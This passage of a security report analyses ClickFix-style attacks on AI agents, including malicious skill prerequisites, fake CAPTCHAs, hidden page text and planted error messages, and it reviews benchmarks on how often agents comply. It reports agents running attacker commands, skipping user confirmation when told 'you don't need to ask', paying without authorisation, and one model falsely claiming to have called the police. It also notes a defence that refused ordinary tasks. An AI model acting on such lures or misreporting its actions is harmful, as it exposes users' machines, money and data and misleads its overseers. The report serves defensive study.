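However, it does not show that the true rate is low, and a low rate would not mean that most people had recognized the lure. Some viewers are on a phone, where the command cannot run. Others do not care enough about the page to complete any check, real or fake. Only people who wanted to continue and could have run the command, but refused, have shown resistance, and nobody has counted them.

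The objection also doesn't affect the steps about provenance and permission. Those steps describe what happens when one person pastes one command, so they would hold even if only one viewer in a million did so.

People may be much more likely to fall for an attack if they were already going to do what the attacker needs. In the two experiments, people had asked for code or agreed to a series of steps, and half or more took the risky step. In the phishing simulations, most people had not asked for the messages, and about one in 20 clicked. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and the experiments were tiny, but it suggests that a fake installation page could fool a much larger share of its visitors than a fake robot check does. Researchers could test this by showing the same harmless command to people who came to install a program and people who came to read an article, and recording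 who ran it.

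## Case reports of agents that followed copied commands

Agents are often in the same position as a person who visits a page to install something. A user has given them a task, they must get past a page to finish it, and they are expected to follow written steps. Researchers began testing ClickFix-style pages on agents in 2025, and by early 2026 attackers were publishing instructions that agents could read and run.

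### Claude at a fake robot check

At a workshop in San Francisco on 15 May 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger presented a ClickFix attack on an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was controlling a desktop by mouse and keyboard. Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix*, his write-up of the attack, describes nearly the same steps as those used in ClickFix attacks on people.

Claude visited a page that looked like a visitor check and clicked a button on it. A script then copied a command to the clipboard that would download and run another script, as a one-line installer does. The page then showed instructions and a picture of the terminal icon to look for. Claude found the icon on the desktop, opened the terminal, pasted the command, pressed Return, and went back to click "OK". The downloaded script opened the Calculator app, according to PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on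 AI systems. An attacker's script could have done anything the logged-in user could do.

As on an ordinary ClickFix page, the command was hidden until Claude pasted it. Rehberger also tried displaying the command as text and asking the agent to type it into the terminal, which he says worked "pretty well" too. So the attack probably didn't depend on hiding the command. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could presumably have explained what a download-and-run line does. Some people in Cao and colleagues' survey likewise explained a pasted script correctly but still missed the malicious part.

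Rehberger reports that Claude rarely refused, and hardly ever did once he reworded the page so that it no longer resembled a test for humans. He thinks it had refused because the original wording resembled a CAPTCHA, which Anthropic had trained it to hand over to the user. If he is right, the refusals are weaker evidence of caution about unknown commands than they seem, because they came from a rule about robot checks. The rule would still have stopped some real lures, because many were fake robot checks.

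Rehberger gives no count of runs or refusals, so "rarely" could mean one time in five or one in fifty. He also adjusted the page until it worked reliably, as attackers do, so the demonstration shows only that the attack was possible. He recorded it before Claude 4 came out, and the model he tested is now several generations old.

Rehberger (2025), in *Agentic ProbLLMs*, a set of slides from December, places this demonstration after an earlier one, also with Claude controlling a computer. In the earlier demonstration, the web page contained a single sentence asking the computer to download a "Support Tool" and launch it. The page had no fake error, robot check or clipboard script. Most of a ClickFix page exists to give people a reason to launch a strange program, but the agent apparently needed only the request. Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic, which closed the report as informative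 on the grounds that its disclaimer already covered the risk.

### Instructions that people cannot see

In August 2025 Guardio published a test called PromptFix, which it described as a version of ClickFix for AI. The test targeted Comet, a Perplexity browser with a built-in agent that clicks links and completes tasks. In Guardio's *Scamlexity*, the imagined victim receives a message from a doctor's office with a link to blood test results and asks the agent to deal with it. The link leads to a fake CAPTCHA.

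A person would see an ordinary checkbox on the page. The page also contained a text box hidden by its styling, which Comet read along with everything else. The hidden text described the check as a special CAPTCHA that an AI could solve for its user by clicking a button. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a harmless file.

Jann Horn's page used the same kind of styling to hide text from people, but its hidden text reached the clipboard when a reader copied the line, while PromptFix's went straight to the model. PromptFix is therefore clearly prompt injection and only loosely related to ClickFix, which depends on the victim reading the instructions. Software that removed invisible text before the agent read a page would stop PromptFix but not Rehberger's attack, because his page displayed its instructions openly and hid only the command, which a script put on the clipboard.

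The test also stopped earlier than Rehberger's. Comet downloaded a file but did not run it, so Guardio's comparison with a "drive-by download" that plants malware depends on the agent or the user later opening the file.

In another test, which Guardio ran several times, it asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs Comet refused, in some it asked the user to finish the purchase, and in others it filled in the saved address and card details and paid. Guardio gives no counts here either. This variation is a reason for caution about any demonstration with only one recorded run, since another run with the same page and agent could have ended differently.

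### Fake prerequisites for OpenClaw skills

The largest real campaign aimed at users of an agent began in January 2026. It targeted users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer, often with access to files, the browser and the shell. Intel 471's *OpenClaw* (2026) dates the agent's first release to November 2025 and its surge in popularity to late January.

Users extend OpenClaw with agent skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, usually headed by a file named SKILL.md, that an agent loads to learn a task. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills, ClawHub, at the time accepted uploads from anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old. The report dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Four days later, seven attackers published 386 more.

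Meller (2026), in *From magic to malware*, describes a typical one, a Twitter skill that was the most downloaded skill on ClawHub when he looked. Its instructions began with a "required dependency" called openclaw-core, which was not needed, and gave links for installing it. The links led to a page designed to get the agent to run a command that decoded and ran a hidden script. That script fetched a second one, which downloaded a program and removed its macOS quarantine flag so that Gatekeeper would not check it. Meller submitted the program to VirusTotal, whose scanners labelled it an infostealer.

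The invented prerequisite serves the same purpose as the fake error on an older ClickFix page, but it is much less conspicuous because real software often needs other software installed first. Antiy found documents of 500 to 700 lines, probably written with AI, that described each skill's functions in detail and put the dangerous link under a heading such as "Prerequisites" or "Setup".

Koi Security disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, reports that Koi checked all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones (about 12%), of which 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign. SC Media adds that Koi researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with his OpenClaw assistant, Alex, and that Koi wrote up the findings from Alex's point of view.

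Antiy's total of 1,184 is more than three times as high because Antiy also searched ClawHub's historical records. Just 12 accounts published all of these skills, and two of those accounts published 1,067 of them. The number of malicious skills is therefore a poor measure of the number of attackers.

Download counts are a slightly better guide to the number of victims. Antiy found 60 malicious skills from one account still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. On the same day as Koi's disclosure, Levi independently reported nine malicious skills from one attacker with about 6,880 downloads. But downloading a skill only copies the instructions. The agent or the user still had to follow them, and the program they fetched had to run. No public figures show how often either step happened.

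ClawHub removed skills and added automated scanning, but the lure reappeared. On 17 May an account published two skills that posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for financial traders. According to Unit 42, both had the same kind of fake prerequisite, with a link to a text-sharing site that held the command. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other, although more than 300 earlier skills had followed the same pattern. Because the command was on another site, attackers could also change it without editing the scanned skill.

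In August, PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) reported that the company Island Technology had found thousands of malicious GitHub repositories posing as skills or MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to other tools. Gurucul's *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes attackers who had also begun putting instructions for agents in emails and documents.

Some attacks from the same months used OpenClaw's name to deceive people who had not installed it yet, so they are not cases of deceived agents. On 2 March, Intel 471 found a copy of the official OpenClaw site whose download button led to a standard ClickFix page. The command that visitors were told to paste installed the Stealc infostealer. A month earlier, the attackers had put the malicious command directly in the "Quick Start" section, where the real site has its one-line installer.

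### One lure and two models

Trend Micro identified 39 skills that called for a fake command-line tool. OpenClaw, an agent that can run on models from different companies, opened the tool's website, read the installation instructions and continued if the model followed them. Trend Micro reported that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped, while with OpenAI's GPT-4o the agent either installed the tool silently or repeatedly prompted the user to install what it called a "driver".

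The skill file contained no malicious code, only a link, and VirusTotal had labelled the file harmless. That left the model's judgment as one of the few checks before the command ran, and in this case whether the attack went ahead seems to have depended on which model was used.

Trend Micro doesn't say how many times it ran each model, which limits what the comparison can show. The two models also came from different companies and were released about a year and a half apart, GPT-4o by OpenAI in May 2024 and Opus 4.5 by Anthropic in November 2025. Opus is the more advanced model, as Trend Micro says, but a few runs can't separate the effects of general ability from those of specific training against such tricks.

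Greater ability may not be enough to protect a model from these attacks. Trend Micro observes that a model must be capable enough to carry out the installation before it can run the command for the user. A weak model might get stuck. The most dangerous model is one that uses the terminal competently but does not treat outside links as suspicious, and better models could make that combination more common, at least for a while.

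The lure here was too different from the one in Rehberger's demonstration for the two results to show that Claude learned to resist ClickFix between May 2025 and February 2026. Newer models have also failed in other tests.

### The agent as go-between

If the agent had shell access, it could run the malicious command itself. With or without that access, it could pass the instruction on to its user, as GPT-4o did with its repeated requests to install the driver.

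Meller argues that an agent that cannot run anything is still dangerous because it can summarise the malicious prerequisite as "the standard install step". The user, who trusts the agent and has not seen the page, then has less cause to hesitate. The summary may also leave out clues that the user might have noticed on the installation page, such as a strange address or a long string of Base64.

In Trend Micro's case, the agent ran the command, but the attackers still needed a person to type a password, which an agent normally doesn't know. The malware was AMOS, the Mac infostealer that attackers had also spread through shared ChatGPT conversations. Once running, it displayed a fake dialog asking for the user's password. The timing favoured the attackers, because a user who has just told an agent to set something up probably expects a password request. The malware then requested permission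 to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Trend Micro points out that OpenClaw users may already have granted that permission.

It is unknown which route claimed more victims, and the reports disagree about whom the attackers were targeting. Trend Micro describes a shift from deceiving people to manipulating agents. Antiy writes that the attackers avoided having OpenClaw do the downloading and relied on users to fetch files and copy commands after reading the documentation. The text-sharing page that Unit 42 found in May supports Antiy's account to some extent, because it explained how to open Terminal with a keyboard shortcut, which an agent that already has a shell does not need to do. However, the attackers may just have reused an old ClickFix page. Either way, the same text could work on both people and agents, so the attackers did not have to choose between them.

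Antiy also thinks technical users would comply because engineers can follow a ClickFix page as far as the command window, which people without IT skills often can't, and because engineers are less wary inside a developers' marketplace than with an unexpected email. Guardio takes nearly the opposite view, that people who have never seen a command line are easier to fool because nothing seems odd to them. Neither company offers data, and both could be right about different lures.

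Guardio recorded a similar handover when it tested Comet with a fake bank email. Comet marked the message as a task from the bank and opened the link, which led to a real phishing page. Comet then prompted the user to enter a password and helped fill in the form. The user never saw the sender's address, which belonged to a new personal account with no connection to the bank.

One skill that Unit 42 examined delivered advertising instead of malware. It offered advice on banks and brokers, and its instructions to the agent were to fetch a list of products from the publisher's server and always use the affiliate links provided. Users received these links as the agent's own recommendations, and the publisher could change them at any time. The server's domain had appeared earlier in pastejacking campaigns.

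*Hackers Use ChatGPT Custom GPTs in ClickFix Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, attackers used customised versions of ChatGPT to impersonate real products and trick people into running PowerShell commands. The attackers set up the chatbots themselves and didn't need to deceive an agent, so the case doesn't show whether an agent can tell a bad instruction from a good one. It does suggest that attackers expect people to follow a command more readily when a chatbot recommends it, though no study has measured whether people do.

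### A person who passed the command to an agent

A deceived person can also pass the instruction to an agent. The security company Field Effect responded to such a case on 23 April 2026, on a Mac where a developer was using Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, to run Claude Code. The agent downloaded and ran a program, which was again AMOS. It came from a domain that had already appeared in a ClickFix campaign with fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code.

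Field Effect concludes that the attackers deceived the operator, who then prompted the agent to download and run the malware, but it does not say exactly what the operator typed. Most likely, someone looking for help with Claude Code found one of the fake guides and gave its instructions to the agent instead of opening a terminal. The user would have fallen for the usual ClickFix deception, and the agent would have had good reason to treat the command as the user's own request because the user had supplied it.

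The malware kept showing a fake macOS password dialog until it received the correct password. It uploaded the stolen data less than two minutes after the first download, then installed a second program that would start again after a reboot.

Every malicious command came from the Cursor agent, which made the attack harder to spot because coding agents routinely download scripts, change file permissions and read many files in quick succession. The developer also kept using the session during the attack, so harmless commands were mixed in with the malicious ones. In an ordinary ClickFix attack, by contrast, security software can detect that a person who never uses PowerShell has suddenly started it.

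### Error messages and other text in a project

Coding agents read a lot of text that their users never look at. In June 2026, researchers from 0DIN, an AI security group at Mozilla, used this to build the closest equivalent so far to the fake error messages that ClickFix began with. SecurityWeek describes a GitHub repository with normal-looking setup notes. When a user asks Claude Code to get the project running, it follows the notes and installs a software package. If anything uses the package before a setup step, the package produces an error message containing a command to fix the problem. Claude Code runs the command, which ends up giving the attacker remote control of the developer's machine.

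TA571's fake Word document worked the same way in March 2024, presenting a failure together with its supposed fix. The agent's version is harder to fault, though, because programmers constantly see genuine error messages that suggest a command, and running it is usually correct. The repository held no malicious code for a scanner to find. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), mentions "hidden prompts", but that wording would fit PromptFix better, because here the suggested command was visible to anyone reading the error message. The user could not see where the command led.

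Later in the summer Rehberger published another demonstration with Claude Code. This time Claude detected that the machine had been compromised, but only after the malware had started. Claude Code was in Auto Mode, in which a classifier allows or blocks the agent's commands. Willison (2026) points out that the classifier had let the malware start and then blocked the command Claude used to try to stop it.

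An agent asked only to read code can still be led to run an attacker's code. The AI Now Institute showed this with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using models that included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The user asked the agent to assess the security of someone else's software library, and text planted for the agent led it to run the attacker's code. These models are newer than the Opus 4.5 that stopped at the fake prerequisite in Trend Micro's test. The two results don't contradict each other, because the lures differed, but the AI Now test shows that newer models can still follow planted instructions.

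Attackers used the method in a real attack on Cline, another coding agent. Its developers had an AI bot that sorted incoming problem reports on GitHub. According to LWN (2026), an attacker put an instruction in the title of a report, the bot carried it out, and the attacker obtained the token needed to publish new versions of Cline. For the next eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline also got OpenClaw without agreeing to it. Users downloaded the release about 4,000 times before the developers withdrew it.

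In the Cline attack, the bot treated a stranger's sentence as an order, and its access made the rest of the attack possible. The case is unusually clear because no person read a lure or pasted anything, so there is no deceived user to share the blame. The altered release was downloaded 4,000 times, and the bot had to obey only once for that to happen.

The most recent report, *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 26 October 2026), concerns AGENTS.md, a file in which developers leave instructions for coding agents. An agent is supposed to obey that file when it comes from its own user's project, and a malicious copy exploits this.

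### Install commands with no attacker behind them

In most of these cases, a researcher or criminal wrote the text to deceive. A field test from the summer of 2026 involved no intent to deceive, and it is the best evidence of what agents do in ordinary work.

Many websites publish a file called llms.txt, which helps AI agents navigate the site's documentation. Researchers at an Israeli startup collected 8,265 of these files from 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500. The files on 120 of those domains, roughly 2%, pointed to a software package or domain name that nobody had registered. Anyone could have registered those names and used them to supply whatever they liked. The researchers registered a few and put harmless packages there that contacted the researchers' server when a machine ran them.

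*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a machine at a Fortune 500 company installed one of the packages within an hour. A few dozen more machines followed, some at other Fortune 500 companies and some at startups. The packages also recorded which program had started the installation, and these programs included the coding agents Claude, Codex and Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that the people supervising them do the same.

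These agents were in use at real companies, and nobody had tuned a page to get past them. The few dozen responses can't be used to calculate how often agents installed the package, because nobody knows how many read the files and installed nothing, or how many never needed it. The records show which program ran the installation, but not whether a person had approved it first.

The security company Aikido found a case in which an AI model writing a skill had apparently made up a plausible package name. Other skills copied the command containing that name, and agents followed it. Aikido says most people just pressed "y" when the system asked for confirmation. An Aikido researcher registered the name before anyone else could misuse it.

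Nobody wrote these commands to deceive, so there was no deceptive wording for a model to detect. The llms.txt files came from the companies' own websites, and their install commands looked ordinary. The only warning sign was that nobody owned the package name, which an agent could have discovered by checking the registry before the researchers claimed it. After that, a check would have returned an ordinary-looking package. A developer who copied the same line from the same documentation would have installed it too, so the test doesn't show whether agents are easier to fool than people.

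## Controlled tests of agents and the comparison with people

Case reports show that agents sometimes run an attacker's commands, but they rarely include how often an agent met the same trick and refused. In a controlled test, researchers choose the tasks and record every run, so they can count both outcomes. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Success might mean running a script, clicking a download button or sending money, depending on the test, so rates from different tests are not directly comparable.

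### Setup scripts that agents ran unread

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) includes the test closest to running a copied command. It has 300 tasks for agents that operate a Linux desktop from screenshots. The user's request is always harmless, and the danger comes from something the agent meets or does while carrying it out. In 13 of the tasks, the agent works on a software project whose README (its introductory notes) includes an instruction to run a setup script that contains harmful code.

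Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 10 of the 13 tasks, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 in 9. With only 13 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Opus's harm rate is about 42% to 87%. Neither model ever read a setup script before running it, and most people who paste a one-line installer don't read the script either.

The scoring also makes the agents look somewhat worse than they would in a single attempt, because the researchers ran each task three times and counted the attack as successful if any run caused harm. By this measure, the attack succeeded against Opus on 144 of the 300 tasks (48.0%). Opus caused harm in all three runs on 89 of those tasks and in one or two runs on the other 55, so its rate per run was between 36% and 42%. The attack succeeded on 73.0% of tasks against Sonnet and on more than 90% against most of the other agents. Some tasks involve no deception, such as forwarding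 a document that happens to contain passwords, so these totals don't measure how easily the agents are fooled.

In tasks where an email carried a malicious script, Opus displayed the file's contents before running anything and noticed giveaway names such as "exfiltrate_key". It didn't do this for scripts inside a tidy project with a well-written README. Opus seems to have checked less carefully when the surroundings looked professional, and fake installation pages look professional because they copy real ones.

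Ding and colleagues also found that splitting up a task makes an agent easier to mislead. In a system called CoAct-1, one model divides the user's request into small steps and another carries them out. Sonnet working alone recognised one email as phishing and refused to run the attached script. When it received the same job as a list of steps, it downloaded the script and ran it. The researchers then reran 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused when working alone. The attack succeeded on 27.9% of them when Sonnet received the original request and on 79.1% when it received a list of steps.

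ClickFix instructions also split one alarming act into small, familiar steps. Nobody has tested whether splitting it up makes people more likely to comply, but the result for Sonnet makes this worth testing.

Another 50 tasks used fake pop-ups, and the attack succeeded if the agent clicked the option to trust the message. Sonnet clicked it in 94% of these tasks and Opus in 44%. That click resembles the first click on a fake robot check, before any command is involved. Opus, the more capable model, sometimes worked out that the pop-up was not a real browser message, so it did much better than Sonnet here, although it did barely better on the setup scripts.

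The researchers tried two defences on 50 tasks that Opus had failed every time. The first was an instruction to look for harmful actions and refuse them. It cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 50% against Opus, but only from 98% to 84% against Sonnet, and made no difference to EvoCUA-8B, a small open model. The second, MirrorGuard, monitors an agent's reasoning and steps in when it detects a risk. It cut the rate against EvoCUA-8B from 100% to 24%. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, so some of its protection came from refusing tasks whether or not they were harmful.

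### Running code without a terminal

A ban on opening the terminal would not stop every attack of this kind. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests by a Microsoft team on Operator, OpenAI's browser-using agent. In one test, Operator followed what looked like a helpful tip in a technical forum post. It took several ordinary steps, including installing a web app, saving files and opening a download, which together ran the researchers' code.

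The outcome was the same as in a ClickFix attack, although Operator never pasted a command into a shell. The code ran inside Operator's container, which is isolated from the user's computer, and this would have limited the damage. OpenAI has since blocked this method of attack.

In a second test, a fake GitHub discussion of a software bug linked to a malicious project. Operator accepted the proposed fix and downloaded the scripts. The setup resembled the fake error messages on early ClickFix pages, but the test ended at the download. Operator was supposed to ask its user before doing anything risky, but the team found that wording such as "you don't need to ask" could make it skip asking.

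Jones and colleagues give no success rates, so these tests show only that the attacks were possible in 2025. They report similar weaknesses in several other, unnamed agents.

### Persuasion on ordinary web pages

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, tested whether the persuasion used on people also works on web agents. They built 500 tasks in five everyday settings, including shopping, job applications and surveys. Each page paired a risky request with a reason to comply, such as a prize or an official-looking notice. The requests included downloading an untrusted file, granting a permission, and handing over personal or financial details. All five open-source agents tested ran on GPT-4o, the older model that fell for the fake prerequisite in Trend Micro's comparison.

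The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, with little difference among the five agents (62.6% to 72.0%). For malicious downloads, the average was 69.9%. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent's log included the risky step, such as choosing to download a file, but they didn't test whether the agent would then run the file. Choosing to download a file is one step short of running a command, and about as far as the Comet browser got in Guardio's test.

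The most effective pages presented the request as the next part of the task (76.0%) or as coming from a trusted organisation (75.8%). Urgency, which is common in scams aimed at people, was the least effective at 62.6%. In a smaller trial, the agents were registering for a course when the form asked for something risky. With no added persuasion, the attack succeeded 55.0% of the time. Adding a sentence that told the agent to continue so it could complete its registration raised this to 78.4%. When the sentence named a different course, the rate fell to 48.4%.

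So over half of the attacks in that trial needed no persuasion, and the most useful addition was one that matched the agent's task. InstallFix pages have the same advantage with people. The agents' instructions did not reliably protect them either. Agents took the risky step in slightly more than half of the tests where it contradicted the user's request, such as downloading a program after the user had forbidden downloads.

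The agent refused in about 72% of the failed attacks. In the rest, it ran out of time, clicked on something that didn't respond, or chose the wrong part of the page. A more capable agent with the same judgment would make fewer such mistakes and so fall for more attacks. The reverse happened on copies of 26 real websites, where attack success dropped by 12.4%, mainly because the agents struggled with the more complicated pages.

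Their defence, Supervisor, compares each planned action with known facts and the user's goal before the agent carries it out. They report that it reduced attack success by up to 78.1% on average and added 7.7% to the running time. Such a check should catch a news article that contains an instruction to run a terminal command. It would be less effective against a fake installation page, where running a command is the user's goal, unless the known facts included the genuine page's address.

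### Scams by message

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026) reports the broadest of these tests. The researchers gave agents simulated payment, shopping, work and other apps, and GPT-5.4 played a scammer who could contact the agent only by message. In one task, the scammer poses as the user's mother and claims that his father is in hospital. The scammer asks for $50 for parking, then for more money, and later sends a link to a fake hospital bill. The attack succeeds if the agent transfers money without authorisation or gives away login details.

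There are 160 tasks in Chinese and 160 in English. Eleven models attempted the Chinese set, with success rates from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Rates on the English set ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%, but the two ranges are not directly comparable because GPT-6 was not tested in English. Of the ten models that attempted both sets, five had higher success rates in English and five had lower ones. Their average was only slightly higher in English, at 59.8% compared with 57.6% in Chinese.

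He and colleagues repeated every task with a prompt injection added to the scammer's messages, such as an order to ignore the safety rules and make the transfer. The table shows the attack success rates for some of the models.

| Model | Chinese | Chinese with injection | English | English with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
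| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 36.9% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was easier to fool when the message contained no injection. The injection's blatant order apparently helped the model recognize the attack, and without it the request sounded ordinary. A good ClickFix lure is likewise just a page with steps to follow, with nothing that looks like an attack on the model. A model could therefore be excellent at spotting injections and still follow those steps.

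The safety prompt, a set of added instructions about scams, helped both models that received it, but the benefit nearly disappeared for GPT-5.4 in English once the scammer used injection. The prompt also raised GPT-5.4's refusal rate for legitimate requests from 45% to 55%. In the Chinese tasks, GLM-5's false claims to have taken actions, such as calling the police, rose from 187 to 221 with the prompt, and a user who read such a claim would think the agent had dealt with the scam.

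Training Qwen3-8B against scams that another model kept revising had a larger effect, cutting its rate on the Chinese tasks from 84.3% to 38.8%.

The agents seldom checked the scammer's claims, even when they could phone the relative or look up the bill. In the Chinese tasks they verified an average of 14.5% of the claims they could check, and no model reached 32%. Attack success jumped at the third of the four difficulty levels, where these checks became unavailable. He and colleagues conclude that verification is the main defence. But at that level the scammer also gains detailed knowledge of the user's life, including medical records and past payments, so the test can't separate the two causes. This extra knowledge may explain much of the jump, since the agents made so few checks when they could.

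None of the tasks requires the agent to run a command, so this test is the least like ClickFix. It still helps show whether an agent will question a plausible story before acting on it.

### Results for newer models

AI developers publish much lower rates than these, mostly for prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempted attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model controlled a desktop, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attackers allowed up to 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

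For coding, Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's attack success rates of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5, released in June 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

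OpenAI's numbers are similar. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average attack success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for the three GPT-5.6 models when instructions were hidden in emails, web pages, code and other material they read. Both companies have since released stronger models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), which again covers prompt injection. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes its benchmark as the only known one with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released in October.

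These results are a real improvement, but a determined attacker can succeed more often than a benchmark average suggests. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) asked Fable 5 to summarise a project that contained only a simple README. In two of ten runs, the agent examined the untrusted code carefully and refused to run it. Four runs triggered Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are separate filters. In other runs, Fable 5 executed the code without asking, although the user had only wanted a summary. veganmosfet thought Fable 5 was probably still harder to fool than Opus 4.8.

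This is consistent with the 0.41%, because a benchmark averages over many attacks, most of which fail, whereas veganmosfet refined one attack against one product. Criminals also refine individual attacks, and they only need to publish the version that works.

The developers' tests also leave out much of what makes ClickFix effective. In a typical injection test, the planted text tries to divert the agent from its task. A fake installation guide instead helps the agent finish its task, but with one address changed. We therefore can't infer from zero successful attacks in 129 injection scenarios how often Opus 5 would run the command on such a page.

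### Which comparisons with people hold up

The agents were told to complete a task on the deceptive page, while employees in phishing simulations could ignore the email. Comparing the agents' 69.9% rate for malicious downloads with the roughly 5% of employees who click on a simulated phishing email therefore doesn't show that agents are 14 times easier to fool.

In the small experiments on folder access and altered code, where people also had a task to finish, half or more of them took the risky step. Many of the agents' rates are similar. This suggests that much of the apparent gap comes from comparing agents that had a task to finish with people who were free to walk away, though it doesn't show that people and agents are equally vulnerable.

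Comparisons within a single test are more reliable than comparisons across tests. We can say that Opus 4.5 resisted fake pop-ups better than Sonnet 4.5 because both faced the same 50 tasks under the same rules. We can also compare one model with and without a safety prompt, or two versions of a page that differ in one sentence. Comparing Opus 4.5's 48.0% in one benchmark with Opus 5's zero in another would not measure progress, because the attacks and the definitions of success both differed.

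Two benchmarks of manipulative web design, DECEPTICON and SusBench, tested people and agents on the same pages, using tricks such as pre-selected options and misleading wording. In DECEPTICON, agents fell for the tricks more often than people did, while SusBench found that people and agents were vulnerable to many of the same designs. This is some evidence that agents can be easier to steer. But accepting an unwanted extra at a checkout is a much smaller step than running a stranger's command, and people may become more careful as requests become more unusual. The tests of setup scripts, web persuasion and message scams had no human participants, so they don't allow a direct comparison.

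### Where agents have an advantage

An agent can decode Base64 instantly, download a script without running it, and explain each line, which most people can't do. These abilities should give agents a large advantage against ClickFix, but the tests suggest that agents often don't use them. Opus 4.5 read the emailed scripts but not the setup scripts, and Fable 5 looked carefully in only two of veganmosfet's ten runs. A product could require its agent to inspect every unfamiliar command before running it, which would be impractical to demand of office workers.

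Even a careful inspection can miss an attack, because whoever controls the download address can send the inspector a harmless file and a different one later.

Agents also don't get tired or impatient. If people stop reading security checks after seeing hundreds of them, an agent should have an advantage over them. It can apply the same rule to every page, and a developer can change that rule for all users at once.

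In practice, agents are less consistent. Sonnet had refused the 43 selected tasks every time, but when the researchers reran them, it caused harm on 27.9%. Ding and colleagues also found that when Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step, before starting work. A ClickFix page usually appears later, after the agent has accepted a harmless task. Opus's success against pop-ups shows that a model can detect a threat partway through a task, but models don't yet do this reliably.

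### Where agents are more exposed

For most people, the best warning is that a request to open the Run dialog is unusual. A coding agent doesn't have this warning because it runs commands as part of its normal work.

Permissions matter less to the comparison than one might expect, because a person who pastes a command runs it with all of their own access. An agent on the same account can do no more harm with that command than the person could, and an agent in a container can do less. The danger grows when a user gives an agent standing access to email, cloud accounts and company servers and lets it act without approval, because a single bad command can then reach systems that the user might not have opened that day.

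Agents act so quickly that people have fewer chances to intervene. A person following ClickFix instructions spends several seconds finding the right dialog and may hesitate or ask a colleague. An agent can read a page and run its command before the user has looked at the screen. An agent can also visit far more pages than a person, so it can run more malicious commands overall even if it is less likely to do so on any one page.

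Suppose, using invented rates, that a person meets ten malicious pages in a year and has a 2% chance of running the command on each. An agent has only a 0.5% chance per page but meets 200 of them. If every page is an independent trial, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the rate per page and n is the number of pages.

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious pages met in a year | 10 | 200 |
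| Chance of running the command on each | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected number of commands run | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance of running at least one | 18% | 63% |

The agent is less likely than the person to be compromised by each malicious page, but it is more than three times as likely to have been compromised by the end of the year because it encounters 20 times as many of them. For the two to face the same risk, the agent's chance of being compromised per page would have to be about 20 times lower than the person's, or 0.1%.

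Nobody appears to have published the real values. An agent that works only inside one company's code might encounter fewer malicious pages than its user does. Assuming independent trials probably also exaggerates the agent's risk. In desktop-control tests of Opus 4.6, 17.8% of single attack attempts succeeded. If repeated attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% after eight attempts, but attackers needed up to 200 to reach it. The model must therefore have resisted some attacks almost every time and fallen for others easily.

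### One lure against many copies

That pattern becomes more dangerous when thousands of people use the same model. People differ in what they know, what they want and how suspicious they are, so a lure that fools one employee will usually fail on many others. Copies of an agent have the same training and often the same instructions, so a page that reliably fools one copy will probably fool most others that visit it while doing a similar task.

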